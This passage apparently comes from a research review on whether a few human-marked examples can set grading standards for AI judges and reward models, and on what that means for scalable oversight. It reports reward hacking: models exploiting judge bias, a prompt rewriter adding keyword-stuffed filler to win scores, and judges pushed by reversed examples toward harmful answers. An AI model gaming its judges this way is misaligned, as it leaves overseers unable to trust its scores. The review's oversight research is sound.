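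Accuracy on chat questions also varied more with one example, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points over four runs, compared with 1.9 points with eight examples. When the examples favoured more harmful or dishonest responses, the model's choices matched these reversed preferences up to 89 percent of the time.

Hong and colleagues then used eight pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions to define the reward for training a model on other problems. The trained model solved 53.8 percent of a 500-problem test, compared with 50.4 percent for a model whose reward came from checking the final answers. This is direct evidence that a few examples can define a useful reward for new problems, but weak evidence that they work better than checking answers, because a model trained with another version of the reward model solved 50.2 percent and the differences are within sampling error.

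Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found nearly the opposite in reward models that read examples of one person's preferences. When they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, about 86 percent of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models still used the examples, since including them greatly raised accuracy on the training data. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts such as the topics of the person's earlier questions. A reward model can thus depend heavily on its examples without learning the standard they are meant to show.

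### Carrying a standard to work people cannot check

Scalable oversight concerns work that people cannot reliably check. One approach listed in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) is easy-to-hard generalisation, in which people supervise easier tasks and hope that the result carries over to harder ones. Exemplars offer a version of this that takes little human effort, since people mark only a few pieces of work that they understand and a judge applies the same standard to the rest.

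| Step in the argument | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People can mark the examples correctly | Tested | Human markers agreed well on school essays but hardly at all on the Durham physics essays |
| A judge can use the examples to mark similar work better | Tested | Exemplars helped with the American school essays but made GPT-4o much worse on a physics exam |
| The judge applies the same standard to work that people cannot check | Inferred | Tests on new problems used work with known answers |
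| Training on the judge's scores improves such work | Inferred | Hong and colleagues showed improvement on mathematics with known answers |

The third step is the hardest to test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that nobody can directly measure whether a skill has carried over to a task that nobody can evaluate. It suggests either developing a theory good enough to predict when skills carry over or finding better ways to check the difficult work.

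One reason for doubt is that the examples people can mark may not represent the work they cannot. Among the research reports a reviewer can check, those that sound careful may also be the correct ones, so the reviewer's marks would be consistent with rewarding either quality. A report that sounds careful but contains a hidden mistake would separate the two, but the reviewer can use it as an exemplar only after finding the mistake. This difficulty with exemplars is inferred, but a related problem has occurred in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt the developers tuned on 15 code directories. The judge agreed exactly with human labels 80 percent of the time on those directories, but only 51.9 percent of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

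Using several judges would not necessarily reveal such a mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Here it is about 3.5. For three leading models from different companies, ρ was 0.56, which makes them worth only 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026) report similar losses, with nine judges worth about 2.2 and 21 worth about 2.6.

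Giving every judge the same misleading exemplar would probably raise the correlation between judges further. This is an inference, because Hossain and colleagues varied the models and the prompt style but not the exemplars. If the correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.4, ten judges would be equivalent to 2.2 independent judges instead of 3.5. Giving each judge different exemplars might help, unless one person chose them all.

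Training adds a further problem because it pushes the model toward whatever the judge scores highly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Averaging many scores removes only the noise, so a model can still raise its score by increasing the bias term. If the judge favours responses that resemble its exemplar, the model can learn to produce them without seeing the exemplar.

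Parts of this process have occurred without a deliberately misleading exemplar. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the judge favoured certain keywords, and a program that automatically rewrote prompts exploited this by adding an empty introduction full of them to every explanation. *Constitutional AI* reports that overtrained models often ended their answers to harmful requests with stock reassurances. Neither case shows that an exemplar caused the preference. A direct test would train two models with judges whose prompts differ only in the style of the exemplar, then compare how the models write.

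### Standards that are hard to write down

Supporters of examples can reply that written rules have limits too. Bowkis and colleagues note that people can easily recognise a bus in a picture without being able to specify exactly what makes it one. Good writing may be similarly hard to define. In the study of American school essays, examples improved agreement with human markers even though the prompt already contained the official rubric.

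Examples can also show a model what the task is. In *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model had to predict how much its rewards would vary over repeated attempts at a problem. Without examples, 87.6 percent of its predictions failed, often because it tried to solve the problem instead.

Some of what examples convey can be put into words. Lail and Markham's one-sentence criteria worked better than their examples. In Otero and Parapar's search experiments, a description written from relevant documents helped the judge at least as much as the documents themselves.

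The reply is strongest where people can recognise good work but cannot define what makes it good. It does not help where human judgment is systematically wrong, because people would mark the examples wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot. Non-experts could mark some easy cases to serve as examples, and a judge could then mark harder work with and without them. Experts' marks, hidden from the non-experts and the judge, would show whether the examples still helped as the work became more difficult.
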